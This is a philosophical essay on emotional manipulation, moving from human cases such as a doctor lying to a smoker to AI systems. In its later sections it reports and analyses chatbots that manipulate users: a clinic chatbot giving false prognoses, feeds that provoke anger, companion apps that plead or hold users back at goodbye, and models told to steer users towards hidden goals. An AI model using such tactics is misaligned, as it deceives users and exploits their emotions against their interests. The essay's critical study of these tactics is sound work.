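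The 2021 paper also suggests that playing on someone's fears may not be manipulative if what he wants to do is dangerous. This could be because the danger makes it useful to frighten him or because it makes his fear fitting. To tell which matters, suppose a man is about to drive home on bald tyres and his wife keeps him indoors by convincing him that there is a murderer on the road. He is safer, but his fear has nothing to do with his tyres, and most people would say that she manipulated him.

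A target might also approve of the influence afterwards, as a smoker who is alive ten years later may thank his doctor for having lied. But he could be grateful for the result and still resent the method, and Dunstan observes that a lie someone would later be thankful for is still a lie. Later approval is also poor evidence if the influence helped to produce it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) discusses a hypothetical AI system that changes its users' opinions about what counts as manipulation. People can do this too, and if later approval settled the question, a husband who had taught his wife to be grateful for his guilt trips would not be manipulating her.

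Consent in advance avoids this problem. Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, asked 1,518 people in the United Kingdom whether they agreed to being nudged. The researchers then made donating to charity the default for everyone. The default worked equally well on those who had agreed and those who hadn't.

Even so, consent seems to bear more on whether an influence is permissible than on what kind of influence it is. If a smoker asks a friend to play on his vanity whenever he reaches for a cigarette, she is still playing on his vanity when she does it, but he can hardly complain.

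### Benefit as a justification

Many philosophers would say the same about benefit. On their view, the benefit to a person may justify an influence but can't show that it wasn't manipulation. Dunstan imagines a heavy smoker who believes in conspiracies. A worried friend tells him that the government uses nicotine to dull people's minds and make them easier to control. She doesn't believe this, but it persuades him to quit. It is natural to say that she manipulated him for his own good, and this doesn't sound contradictory.

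The debate about nudges supports this view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, showing that a paternalistic nudge benefits people does not settle whether it is wrongfully manipulative. If it did, a government could answer the charge of manipulation by proving that its nudges led people to eat better.

Some nudges, such as the pictures of diseased organs that British law requires on tobacco packaging, work on emotion. Dunstan counts these pictures as non-rational counselling, because smokers, especially young ones, don't feel the force of a danger that is many years away. A packet showing a horrible disease that smoking doesn't cause might persuade as many people to stop, but this defence wouldn't cover it, because fear of that disease wouldn't fit the actual dangers of smoking.

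Defenders of nudges also argue that some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, so she may as well choose the order that helps. The Stanford entry gives the counterexample of Jones, who is on a crowded underground train on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a doctor has to use some tone of voice, but that doesn't excuse choosing one to make her patient more frightened than he should be.

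Benefit isn't among the usual conditions for acceptable nudging either. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* identifies three that have become central to the debate: people can easily resist the nudge, it is transparent, and it meets a standard of rationality. People appeal to benefit to justify an influence that fails such conditions. *Functional Mechanisms of Health Behavior Change Techniques*, a review of methods for changing health behaviour, quotes the view that one may bypass a person's reasoning for good reasons, such as impairment, and for good ends, such as keeping her from harming herself.

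Parents often rely on this justification. A father whose daughter is terrified of an injection tells her the nurse is only going to draw on her arm. He may well be right to do this, since she needs the vaccine and is too young to weigh the risks. If she were twenty-five, the vaccine would do her just as much good, but the trick would be outrageous. So whether he may trick her depends partly on her age, not only on the benefit.

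Barnhill also thinks that people can benefit from manipulation, as the heart patient does. She disagrees with this view only about influences like Rove's advice, where the target falls short of an ideal in a way that typically benefits the target.

### Why helpful manipulation may still be wrong

If manipulation were wrong only because it harms the target, nothing would count against manipulating people for their own good. Few philosophers, if any, accept that conclusion. Most people think harm makes manipulation worse, but that a smoker whose doctor lied to him has a complaint even if the lie made him healthier.

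Tonya's case helps show what the complaint might be. Irving is probably right to keep her away from her abusive partner, even by a trick. But if sitting up with her and talking would have worked just as well, that would have been better. If so, the trick was pro tanto wrong, although the good it did outweighed the wrong.

A common explanation is that manipulation interferes with a person's autonomy, her ability to run her own life. This seems to fit Tonya's case badly, because Irving helps her carry out her own decision. A defender can reply that he interferes with her choice tonight even if he leaves her freer in the long run. The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much here. She argues that manipulators leave their targets to make their own choices, and that autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. Her argument works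 better for flirting than for the doctor's lie, because the smoker, though he chooses for himself, does so in the false belief that he has only a year to live.

Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation, and that when it is wrong, it infringes some other right. The smoker presumably has a right to be told the truth about his lungs, so Gibert can explain why the lie wrongs him even though he benefits from it. It is harder to say what right the flirtatious nurse infringes. Perhaps she infringes none, in which case the heart patient has no grounds for complaint.

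Shlomo Cohen would welcome that conclusion. He denies that manipulation is even typically bad, and points to the small ways in which people put one another at ease. Marcia Baron is more moderate. She thinks there is a presumption against manipulation, but that even where it holds, the wrong may be outweighed.

Baron's view seems to fit the medical cases best. The doctor clearly should have avoided lying if she could. It is much less clear that the nurse should have given a lecture on heart disease instead of telling a joke, especially if her patient had already heard the lecture and enjoyed the joke.

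### What people call manipulative

These arguments rely on philosophers' intuitions, and other people may use the word differently. In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) asked Americans to imagine a phone app that strongly influenced what they ate. In some versions the app flashed subliminal images of healthy food, and in others it sent messages giving reasons to eat well. The researchers also varied whether the organisation behind the app shared the participant's interests. Each participant read one version and rated how manipulative, objectionable and welcome the influence was, from 1 to 100.

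People found the app less manipulative when it gave reasons and also when its source shared their interests. The two factors did not affect all the ratings equally, as the regression weights from 428 respondents show:

| Rating | Effect of giving reasons | Effect of shared interests |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | −11 | −8.9 |
| Objectionable | −7.2 | −11 |
| Welcome | +4.0 | +14 |

How welcome people found the app depended most on whether the source was on their side, but how manipulative they found it depended slightly more on whether it gave reasons. This is roughly what one would expect if people distinguish the kind of influence from its acceptability. In a second story, about voting, however, giving reasons had the larger effect on all three ratings. The ratings were also correlated closely enough that Niker and colleagues treated them as measures of a single thing, which suggests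 that people call an influence manipulative partly because they dislike it.

The experiment doesn't directly test the benefit condition, because the app promoted healthy eating in every version. There doesn't seem to be a study in which people read the same story with two endings, one where the target gains and one where he loses, and judge whether the influencer manipulated him. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* treats how people distinguish manipulation from other influence as an open question.

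### Eight versions of the doctor and the smoker

The three tests are easiest to compare if we vary fit, control and benefit separately. The doctor either tells her patient the truth about his lungs, which merits strong fear, or tells him falsely that he has a year to live. She tells him either when he is calm and can think it over or when he is gasping and can't. Then she offers him either a free stop-smoking course near his home, which works, or an expensive cure that she knows is useless. If she offers the cure, he goes on smoking because he thinks it protects him.

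In the table, the ideal-conditions test is applied only to his fear, and the benefit test depends only on whether he gains. "Yes" means that the appeal is manipulative under that test. The last column is an estimate of what most people would say.

| What she tells him | His state | What he gets | Ideal conditions | Control | Benefit | Likely intuition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Calm | The course | No | No | No | Firm: not manipulative |
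| The truth | Calm | The useless cure | No | No | Yes | Firm: manipulative |
| The truth | Gasping | The course | No | Yes | No | Divided |
| The truth | Gasping | The useless cure | No | Yes | Yes | Firm: manipulative |
| The lie | Calm | The course | Yes | No | No | Fairly firm: manipulative |
| The lie | Calm | The useless cure | Yes | No | Yes | Firm: manipulative |
| The lie | Gasping | The course | Yes | Yes | No | Fairly firm: manipulative |
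| The lie | Gasping | The useless cure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Firm: manipulative |

The benefit test seems to do best when the doctor calmly tells her patient the truth and then sells him the useless cure. His fear is fitting and under control, so only the benefit test counts this as manipulation, and nearly everyone would agree. But she is also trying to make him believe that the cure will help, which she knows is false. Noggle's full account covers beliefs as well as emotions, so it gives the same verdict in all four versions with the cure.

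To see whether the harm or the false belief makes the difference, suppose the doctor sincerely believes in the cure. Her patient loses the same money and goes on smoking, so he is no better off than before. She may be incompetent, but few people would call her manipulative. The honest doctor also leaves a patient worse off without manipulating him when he loses sleep over the true figures and goes on smoking.

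If the doctor lies and her patient joins the course, she hasn't manipulated him according to the benefit test, whether he is calm or gasping. Most people would probably disagree, although a few might side with the colleague who pointed out that she had saved his life, and say that it can't be manipulation if it did him so much good. Barnhill's own definition is harder to apply. A false belief that one is about to die is typically harmful, since people who hold it may leave their jobs or spend their savings. But Barnhill doesn't count simple lies as manipulation, so she would have to decide whether a lie designed to terrify someone is a simple one.

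People are most likely to disagree about the gasping patient who hears the truth and joins the course. Some will say that the doctor gave him no chance to refuse, and others that she told him what he needed to know when he was finally ready to listen. On the bare benefit test, she did nothing manipulative. Barnhill could still call it manipulation, because people who make decisions in a panic typically make bad ones, even though this man made a good one. But Barnhill's definition also requires him to fall short of some ideal, and it isn't obvious that he did, since he had good reason to be terrified and was thinking about exactly the right thing.

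## Whether an AI system can manipulate emotions without clear intentions

In every version of the doctor's story, someone could ask the doctor what she believed and what she was trying to do. Suppose the smoker instead consults a chatbot that a clinic has set up to fill places on a stop-smoking course. The software tries thousands of wordings and keeps those that get the most people to enrol, and before long it is telling nearly everybody that they have a year to live. Nobody at the clinic wrote that sentence or has read it. The patient is as frightened as he was when the doctor lied to him, and his reasons for being afraid are equally bad, but it is hard to say who was trying to frighten him.

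To apply most definitions of manipulation to an AI system, we need to know whether it has beliefs or intentions, and which ones. On Noggle's definition, an influencer manipulates someone's fear only if they are trying to move it away from the level the influencer thinks is right, and it isn't clear that a chatbot thinks any level is right. Philosophers disagree about whether current AI systems have beliefs or intentions at all. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, adds that even if they do, we would struggle to work out which ones. People can use introspection and thousands of years of shared experience to understand one another, but not to understand machines. A recommender system, which picks the posts or videos that someone sees next, seems even less likely than a chatbot to have opinions about what people should feel.

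### Finding an intention, or doing without one

One could look for the intention in the people behind the system. IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception* considers the view that deceiving requires intent, and that intent requires some understanding of other minds. On that view, we might say AI systems without such understanding deceive only as tools of people who intend to. This fits an example in Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, in which a fraudster uses a program to write messages that seem to come from a child in distress. He wants parents to feel a fear that he knows is groundless, so Noggle's account covers him even though he didn't write the words.

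An AI system may produce manipulative content without anyone intending it to. Klenk describes automated A/B testing, in which software compares versions of a web page and installs the most effective one. That page may contain a manipulative trick, although its owner only wanted a page that sells. Tarsney points out that a political campaign's automatically written text messages may mislead voters without any of the staff knowing. We could blame these people for not checking, but they weren't trying to mislead anyone.

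One could also attribute aims to the system itself without supposing that it has a mind. Tarsney reports that Carroll and colleagues (2023) say a system manipulates people if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change them intentionally and covertly. He objects that a system might push people consistently in one direction even if its behaviour doesn't fit any coherent set of aims.

One might therefore define manipulation by its effect on the target, without requiring intention. Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) develop such a view in *Manipulative Machines*, and their summary of it, Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, gives an example of a problem it can face. Someone triggers Daniel's sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. The desire bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him.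 A definition based only on effects has to exclude cases like this.

Pepp and colleagues tentatively favour changing our concept of manipulation to make better sense of what machines do. Otherwise, they think, we may have to admit that we don't know what we mean when we say that algorithms manipulate us. Klenk distinguishes two standards for judging such a change. By the narrow standard, a definition should capture all and only the cases of manipulation. By the broad standard, it also matters whether the definition is practical and has good effects, such as bringing harmful products to a regulator's attention. The broad standard has a drawback, which we can see from Wood's argument against moralised definitions. If we call a product manipulative because the label will help to get it regulated, we can't also use the label to explain why anyone should regulate it.

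### A definition from 2021

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind made an early attempt at a definition for language systems in *Alignment of Language Agents*. They call a system's communication manipulative when a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of these reasons:

1. It has bypassed her rational deliberation.
2. She has adopted a faulty mental state.
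3. She is under pressure, because the system will impose a cost on her if she doesn't do what it says.

The system doesn't need intentions to manipulate, because the condition about benefit largely replaces them. Kenton and colleagues suggest judging benefit by the objective on which the developers trained the system, such as a reward for certain results. This is meant to separate manipulation from error. If the chatbot says "a year" because its medical data are faulty, it has made a mistake, but if training rewarded enrolments and "a year" produced them, it has manipulated the patient.

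However, this notion of benefit is hard to apply. By that measure, a program trained only to predict the next word in a text gains nothing when a reader panics, so it could never count as manipulative. Kenton and colleagues also allow for objectives inferred from how a system behaves in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney finds the first measure too narrow and thinks the second brings back most of the difficulty of deciding what a machine prefers.

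Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition may be too wide, since it seems to include stories that play on emotions and jokes that briefly mislead the listener. They accept this because, for safety, they would rather flag too much than too little. Klenk objects that different kinds of manipulation need different remedies. A notice might help someone who hadn't realised that something was influencing her, but it does nothing for someone who already knows she feels pressured.

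No single definition has replaced this one. Later researchers have tended to separate how a system influences people from what happens to them as a result. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses "process harm" for what is wrong with the means of influence, and holds that deception always involves substantial process harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures process as a model's propensity to manipulate, and outcome as its efficacy in changing what people believe and do. The paper defines harmful manipulation as deliberate, but neither measure could show that a model acted deliberately.

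### Semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney's account of manipulation requires neither intention nor benefit. He thinks AI systems should meet stricter standards than people do. We tolerate a car maker that mentions its own safety award and omits a rival's better one, partly because we expect this and partly because buyers and sellers are about equally clever. Both reasons may fail to apply to a system that can write a different message for each of a million people. Forbidding falsehoods would not be enough, because a system could mislead people with carefully chosen truths.

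His definition relies on what he calls semi-ideal conditions. A person is in these conditions with respect to a choice when she has received all the available relevant information and had enough time to deliberate. A statement is manipulative with respect to that choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse in those conditions. It is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to do the same to her beliefs about it. Suppose the smoker puts his chance of dying within a year at 10 per cent, but would put it at 20 per cent after a week with the medical literature. A chatbot that lowers his estimate to 5 per cent deceives him, and so does one that raises it to 90 per cent.

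The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney doesn't assume that the person understands the information or reasons well about it. He wants conditions that researchers could at least roughly recreate, so that they can find out what people would endorse. The alternative is for developers or regulators to decide what people ought to believe and do. Tarsney worries that this would permit a system to hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects, or exaggerate the benefits of exercise, for people's own good.

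He also asks what the person would endorse for herself as she actually is, which may differ from what she would do if she were fully informed. For example, a patient who had seen all the evidence might not bother with another scan, but could still advise his uninformed self to have one.

By this test, the clinic's chatbot deceives the smoker about how long he has to live. But it doesn't manipulate him with respect to smoking if, after reading everything and thinking it over, he would endorse stopping. The benefit test had a similar problem with the doctor's lie, but the problem is less serious here because Tarsney still objects to the chatbot's statement as deceptive. A larger gap in his account is that emotions matter only through their effects on beliefs and choices. If a chatbot leaves a woman feeling ashamed for weeks without changing anything she believes or does, then on his account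 it has neither deceived nor manipulated her.

Tarsney's standard is close to one that Noggle rejected, the target's own ideals, partly because influencers often don't know what those ideals are. That objection is weaker for software because a developer can test it before release. Tarsney describes a test that compares the choices people make before seeing a system's output, after seeing it, and in conditions as close to semi-ideal as researchers can manage. He admits that testing a single model this way would take thousands of hours of work. He therefore proposes that other AI systems check AI-generated statements and add context, and that each statement come with a record of the model, the prompt and the unedited output.

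Werner's objection to the target's ideals is harder to answer. The son who thinks he should feel dreadful about leaving his mother at Christmas may think so just as firmly after a month of reading and reflection. If a chatbot used that belief to keep him at home, it would lead him towards the choice he endorses.

The definition also covers some innocent statements. An accurate and tactful account of an operation might still tend to scare nervous patients out of having it, even though they would choose it on reflection. Most people wouldn't call that manipulation. Tarsney is willing to extend the word to behaviour we wouldn't ordinarily call manipulative in people, so he could accept this result. But a developer whose chatbot gave such an account could reasonably ask what it should have said instead.

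### What an output is for

On Klenk's indifference view, a manipulator chooses her method for some purpose other than revealing reasons. For software, Klenk suggests replacing her purpose with the function of the output. A button that offers the next video may have the function of keeping people watching. If it doesn't also have the function of revealing reasons to them, it is manipulative, even if nobody at the company meant to manipulate anyone. This suggestion also handles Daniel's case well, because whatever set off his desire presumably had no function like the button's.

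In one of Klenk's examples, a digital health assistant looks at a user's recent purchases and tells her she should be ashamed of a meal she ordered. He thinks the words alone can't show whether this is manipulation, just as "you promised" could be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary reminder. It depends on why the system produced them. The assistant is manipulating people if it reproaches them because reproaches make them open the app more often, but not if it does so to make them grasp a danger to their health. Even then, the reproach may still be unfair. Klenk suggests comparing what a system says with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. A difference would be some evidence of manipulation.

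The clinic's chatbot says "a year" only because those words filled places, so on this view it is manipulative. It would still be manipulative if true figures had filled more places and it had come to use those instead, much like the doctor who is paid for enrolments and never checks her facts.

It is less clear what determines an output's function. If its function is whatever the developers built it to do, then it depends on their intentions again. Its function might instead be the effect that explains why the output survived testing, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. That seems to suit A/B testing better, but it creates a problem for chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers. Every answer would then have the function of pleasing the raters, even if it pleased them by giving good reasons. Klenk sees a risk that all generative AI will count as manipulative, which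 wouldn't help anyone design a better system. Perhaps we should ask why the raters were pleased. If they preferred an answer because it helped them see the relevant reasons, then revealing those reasons is part of what explains the answer.

### A feed that makes people angry

Both proposals are about influence in general. Farina is concerned specifically with emotion, and with systems that recognise it from people's faces or from what they write, what they click and how fast they scroll. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

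1. AI systems, if properly designed, can manipulate people's emotions and behaviour.
2. Emotion influences practical deliberation, in which people evaluate their own motives.
3. So AI systems can manipulate people's practical deliberation, in the sense of restricting it or interfering with it.
4. Practical deliberation is what justifies us in regarding someone as an autonomous agent.
5. Therefore, AI systems can restrict people's autonomy by reducing or removing their capacity to justify their actions.

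She supports the second premise with two views of moral deliberation. The first is that emotions are our moral judgments, and we look for reasons afterwards. Whoever controls a person's emotions would then directly control her judgments. The second is that emotions draw our attention to our values and so help us act on them. Interfering with a person's emotions would then affect which goals and values she adopts.

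Farina imagines a recommender system whose task is to increase the time people spend on a platform. It detects that one user stays longer when he is angry or afraid, and it has a record of what makes him feel that way. It shows him an article on an issue that once provoked him into posting a comment, which drew many replies. He gets angry again and stays. The system might also detect that he is already angry and show him things that make him angrier.

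To explain why this is manipulation, Farina uses Klenk's account from *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, on which an injustice explains manipulated behaviour. In the case of the feed, the injustice could be that the user didn't consent, doesn't know how the system works, or hasn't been told about the profit motive. The system needs no intentions, and Farina allows that the injustice may come from negligence. But in her example the platform's owner, who wants the profit, does have intentions.

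She doesn't object to every system that influences emotion. She thinks a person who can't control how intense an emotion becomes may benefit from an application that warns him or nudges him away from it. He would prefer to have this help, especially if the emotion tends to lead to dangerous behaviour.

That allowance shows that, on Farina's account, lack of control isn't enough to make an influence manipulative. An app that detects a man's panic attack and guides his breathing works on an emotion he can't control. Lack of control isn't necessary either. The user of the feed might be only mildly irritated and able to put his phone down at any time, but keep scrolling because he can't be bothered to stop. Farina's account still counts this as manipulation, because the feed irritated him to keep him there and he didn't know why it showed him the article.

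Control matters more to her conclusion. If the irritated user can still ask himself whether the article is worth another ten minutes, the feed has influenced his deliberation but has hardly removed his capacity to justify what he does. The second premise is only that emotion influences deliberation, and a doctor's honest warning influences it too. To conclude that users lose autonomy, Farina needs to show either that the emotion is strong enough to stop people thinking or that the system arouses it in an objectionable way. She replies to a related objection by citing psychological experiments in which people's surroundings affect their choices without their noticing. But these experiments are better evidence that people can fail to notice an influence than that they couldn't have resisted it.

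Concealment seems to matter more. Suppose the platform labels each article: "We chose this because it will probably make you angry, and angry people stay longer." Farina says manipulation differs from other influence in that people have no access to the influencer's reasons, so the label should remove that ground for calling the feed manipulative. Yet a user might read the label, get angry anyway and waste his evening, just as the son gives in to a guilt trip he sees through. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, holds that there are many everyday examples of unconcealed emotional manipulation, and that the target sometimes actively cooperates.

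Farina could still object to the labelled feed if the user hadn't agreed to it, perhaps because his employer requires him to use the platform. If he signed up knowing all about it, there seems to be no injustice in her sense, and the feed would be more like a horror film he had bought a ticket for. He couldn't have given that consent without the disclosure, so the two conditions are hard to separate. They can be separated in a case where a company secretly switches on the app for panic attacks and the man would have agreed if asked. Farina lists complete unawareness as a problem in its own right, so she would presumably object to this too, though it seems much less bad than the feed.

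Her argument applies whether or not the user's anger is fitting. The article might describe a real scandal that should make anyone angry. Noggle would then have to say that the feed makes the scandal more salient than it should be at one in the morning. Farina can object more directly that the platform is using the user's anger for a purpose it hasn't told him about.

### A chatbot that says it is sad

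A chatbot can also influence people by expressing emotions of its own. For example, when a woman tells a companion chatbot that she is going to bed, it might answer that it will be sad without her. Whether that is deceptive seems to depend on whether the chatbot feels anything, which nobody has settled.

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, distinguish four levels of humanlike design. At the lowest level, a machine makes no humanlike claims. At the second, it has some humanlike features but reminds people that it is a machine. A fitness coach that says "I believe in you!" without such a reminder is at the third level, and a system that claims to have emotions is at the highest. Babel and colleagues call the highest level explicit deception because, they say, machines can't currently have emotions. But they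 also say in a footnote that they are agnostic about whether AI is sentient, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. They define deception as a deliberate attempt to make someone believe something known to be untrue. If nobody knows whether a chatbot feels sad, its claim to be sad doesn't meet that definition.

If the AI system feels nothing, what it told the woman is false, and so is her belief if she took it literally. If it does have feelings, the sentence could still be false, because training might have produced those words whether or not it was sad. The words are therefore poor evidence about its feelings.

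Tarsney's test doesn't depend on what the chatbot feels. It is based on what the woman would believe about the chatbot's feelings if she saw the available information and had time to think. If she would be unsure, a sentence that tends to convince her that the chatbot is sad deceives her, even if it is true. A chatbot that convinces her that it certainly feels nothing also deceives her.

She might also not take it literally. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) discusses Simone Natale's idea that users are involved in their own deception. The woman may doubt that the chatbot will miss her but enjoy being told so, as readers enjoy worrying about a character in a novel. It isn't clear that anything has deceived her, although she might stay up another half-hour out of a pity she would find silly if she thought about it.

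Some expressions of sadness aren't statements. An animated face that droops when the woman says goodnight is neither true nor false, and Cohen discusses the idea that such communication therefore can't be deceptive. He reconstructs Bělohrad's contrary argument that hiding one's intentions gives other people a false belief about one's state of mind. If the chatbot has no state of mind, the woman can still wrongly believe that it has one. She can also be wrong about the company's intentions if she thinks the face is only there to be friendly.

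The goodbye could be manipulative even if the chatbot's sadness were real. The doctor's anger was real, and she still used it to pressure her patient. Conversely, a chatbot that feels nothing might say "I'm sorry to hear that" to someone whose father has died, as a bank clerk might, and few people would call that manipulative. If the company kept the line about being sad because it made people leave later, the line is manipulative on Klenk's view, whatever the chatbot feels. It is also manipulative on Tarsney's view, provided that it tends to keep the woman up and she would on reflection rather have gone to bed. It seems manipulative by Noggle's norms too, since people have no reason to feel guilty about going to sleep, even if a friend will miss them.

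Babel and colleagues would allow an AI system to explicitly claim emotions only in rare cases, such as preventing a suicide, when it might say "I will miss you if you die". Saving a life would surely justify saying this, even if it is false. But if it would work equally well to talk about the people who really would miss the user, the system should do that instead.

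## What has been measured and what the rules say about emotional appeals by chatbots

Some real companion apps behave like the chatbot that tells a woman it will be sad when she goes to bed. These apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and most make money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, so their owners benefit when people keep talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured what happens when a user says goodbye.

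### Goodbyes on six apps

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 common parting expressions. They found at least one in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of those in each of the other two sets. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one. A goodbye is useful to a company that wants people to stay, because it shows when someone is about to leave.

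To find out how the apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, play the user and chat with a companion for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two of the researchers judged which replies were emotionally manipulative. The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 real farewells, although none involved a human user who was leaving.

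By the researchers' criteria, 59 per cent of the replies on PolyBuzz were manipulative, as were 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's average of 37.4 per cent leaves out Flourish. Including it would lower the average to about 31 per cent.

The two judges agreed almost perfectly. That shows that they applied their categories consistently, but not that everything in those categories is manipulation.

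The rates also don't show that anyone wanted the apps to behave like this. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies result from training, developers' instructions or something else. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they talked to popular characters chosen at random. If one of these characters grabs the user by the arm, it may be because somebody wrote the character as jealous and other people enjoy talking to it. To tell whether this is manipulation, we would have to know what the people behind the character intended, on Noggle's definition, or why the app still produces the line, on Klenk's.

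### What kept people talking

The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They asked 1,161 people to chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five lines taken from the apps. People could then end the conversation with a prominent button or continue for up to ten minutes.

The table combines the two studies. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used more than one tactic.

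| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average stay afterwards | Average number of messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | (comparison) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
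| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Holds the user back, for instance by the arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Carries on as if there had been no goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

All five lines kept people longer than the polite farewell did. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, sounds more dramatic than the result. On average, people sent about a quarter of a message after the polite farewell and fewer than four messages after the most effective line, in which Jessie said there was one more thing it wanted to say.

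Afterwards, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when they read the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers used these ratings to estimate which feelings explained the extra engagement. Curiosity explained some of the effect of the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five lines, but not the extra time, which suggests that people were writing short protests. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment seemed to explain any of the extra engagement. These estimates are less reliable than the measurements of time, because people rated their feelings only after the conversation had ended, and those who had stayed might have inferred from staying that they had been curious.

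Guilt played no part, which is surprising because Jessie's plea that it existed solely for the user looks like a guilt trip. But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. The mother with her tin of soup can make her son feel guilty because they have a long history. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might also feel guilty about leaving, though the experiment couldn't show whether that happens.

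Politeness also seems to have mattered. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after Jessie's reply. In about three quarters of them, people said again that they were leaving, and in 43 per cent they were polite about it. One person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to come back after eight in the evening. It is odd to feel awkward about disappointing a program, but this resembles the case of the patient who took a drug because refusing would have been awkward.

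Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked equally well after five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations. Compared with a polite farewell, the hint made people more curious, but it didn't make them expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more.

The comparison with a polite farewell doesn't show how much the emotional wording contributed. Wishing someone a peaceful day leaves them nothing to answer, while the other five lines all invite a reply. People might also have stayed if Jessie had asked, without any emotion, whether they wanted to save the conversation. The researchers would have needed to test a neutral line that also invited a reply.

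### The farewells by fit, control and benefit

Like the bedtime chatbot's line about being sad, Jessie's plea does badly on the ideal-conditions test, because nobody deserves to feel guilty for ending a conversation. The complaint about leaving too soon invites milder guilt, which is equally undeserved.

Curiosity is fitting when there is something worth finding out. A friend who remembers some news as you put on your coat isn't manipulating you when she says there is one more thing. But the researchers had written Jessie's line in advance, and the model presumably had to invent the news when someone asked about it. If the apps work the same way, they make people curious about news that doesn't exist yet.

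Anger is a harder case for the test. People who were annoyed that Jessie had tried to hold them back had good reason to be, and their annoyance led them to write more. If a company keeps the line because it has this effect, it profits from a fitting emotion, much like the politician who makes sexist remarks to provoke a protest. Noggle could say that the line was meant to arouse something else, or that it makes a quarrel with a chatbot seem more important than it is. A chatbot that ignores the goodbye, on the other hand, hardly appeals to emotion at all. It is more like a salesman who pretends not to hear that a customer has to go.

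Very few of these farewells seem to have been manipulative by the control test, since the experiment gives no sign that people generally lost control. The button was easy to see, people stayed for less than two minutes on average, and most of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving. But a few people may have found it very hard to stop, which an average would not show, and a lonely user at home may find it harder than someone taking part in a study.

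By the benefit test, the tactics left participants slightly better off, because they received 17 cents for every extra minute they stayed, although they didn't know this at the time. That is hardly a reason to call the tactics fair. Users at home receive no bonus. They may lose sleep, or they may be glad of the company, since earlier work by De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions can reduce loneliness. To apply Barnhill's version of the test, we would need to know how people who stay out of misplaced pity typically fare. The study didn't follow anyone for long enough to find out, and it didn't include adolescents, whom the researchers consider potentially more vulnerable.

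Most people would probably still call the plea manipulative. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read a goodbye and one of the replies. As a group, they rated all five tested lines as more manipulative than a neutral answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, their intention to stop using the app averaged 70 after the plea and 74 after the reply in which it grabbed the user, compared with 46 after the neutral answer. The average after the hint was 43, which wasn't reliably different from the neutral answer. A company that removed only the lines that drive users away would therefore keep the hint, which works best.

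### Scoring whole conversations

A chatbot can influence someone gradually over a whole conversation as well as in a single farewell line. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses a person's rational deliberation and steers her towards the manipulator's goals. They tested 13 language models in 1,000 invented situations, including one where a person close to retirement has to choose between safe savings and riskier investments.

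No human user took part in these conversations either; GPT-4o played the user for four turns. The researchers gave each tested model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told it never to mention the goal. A version of GPT-4o then judged the conversation, using both the tested model's messages and its private written reasoning. The scores therefore measure how models behave when told to steer a user, not how often they do so in ordinary use.

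The judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, for a maximum total of 150. Four models averaged more than 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. These were among the most capable models in the test, but GPT-5.4, which was about as capable, scored lower. Greater ability alone therefore doesn't seem to make a model manipulative.

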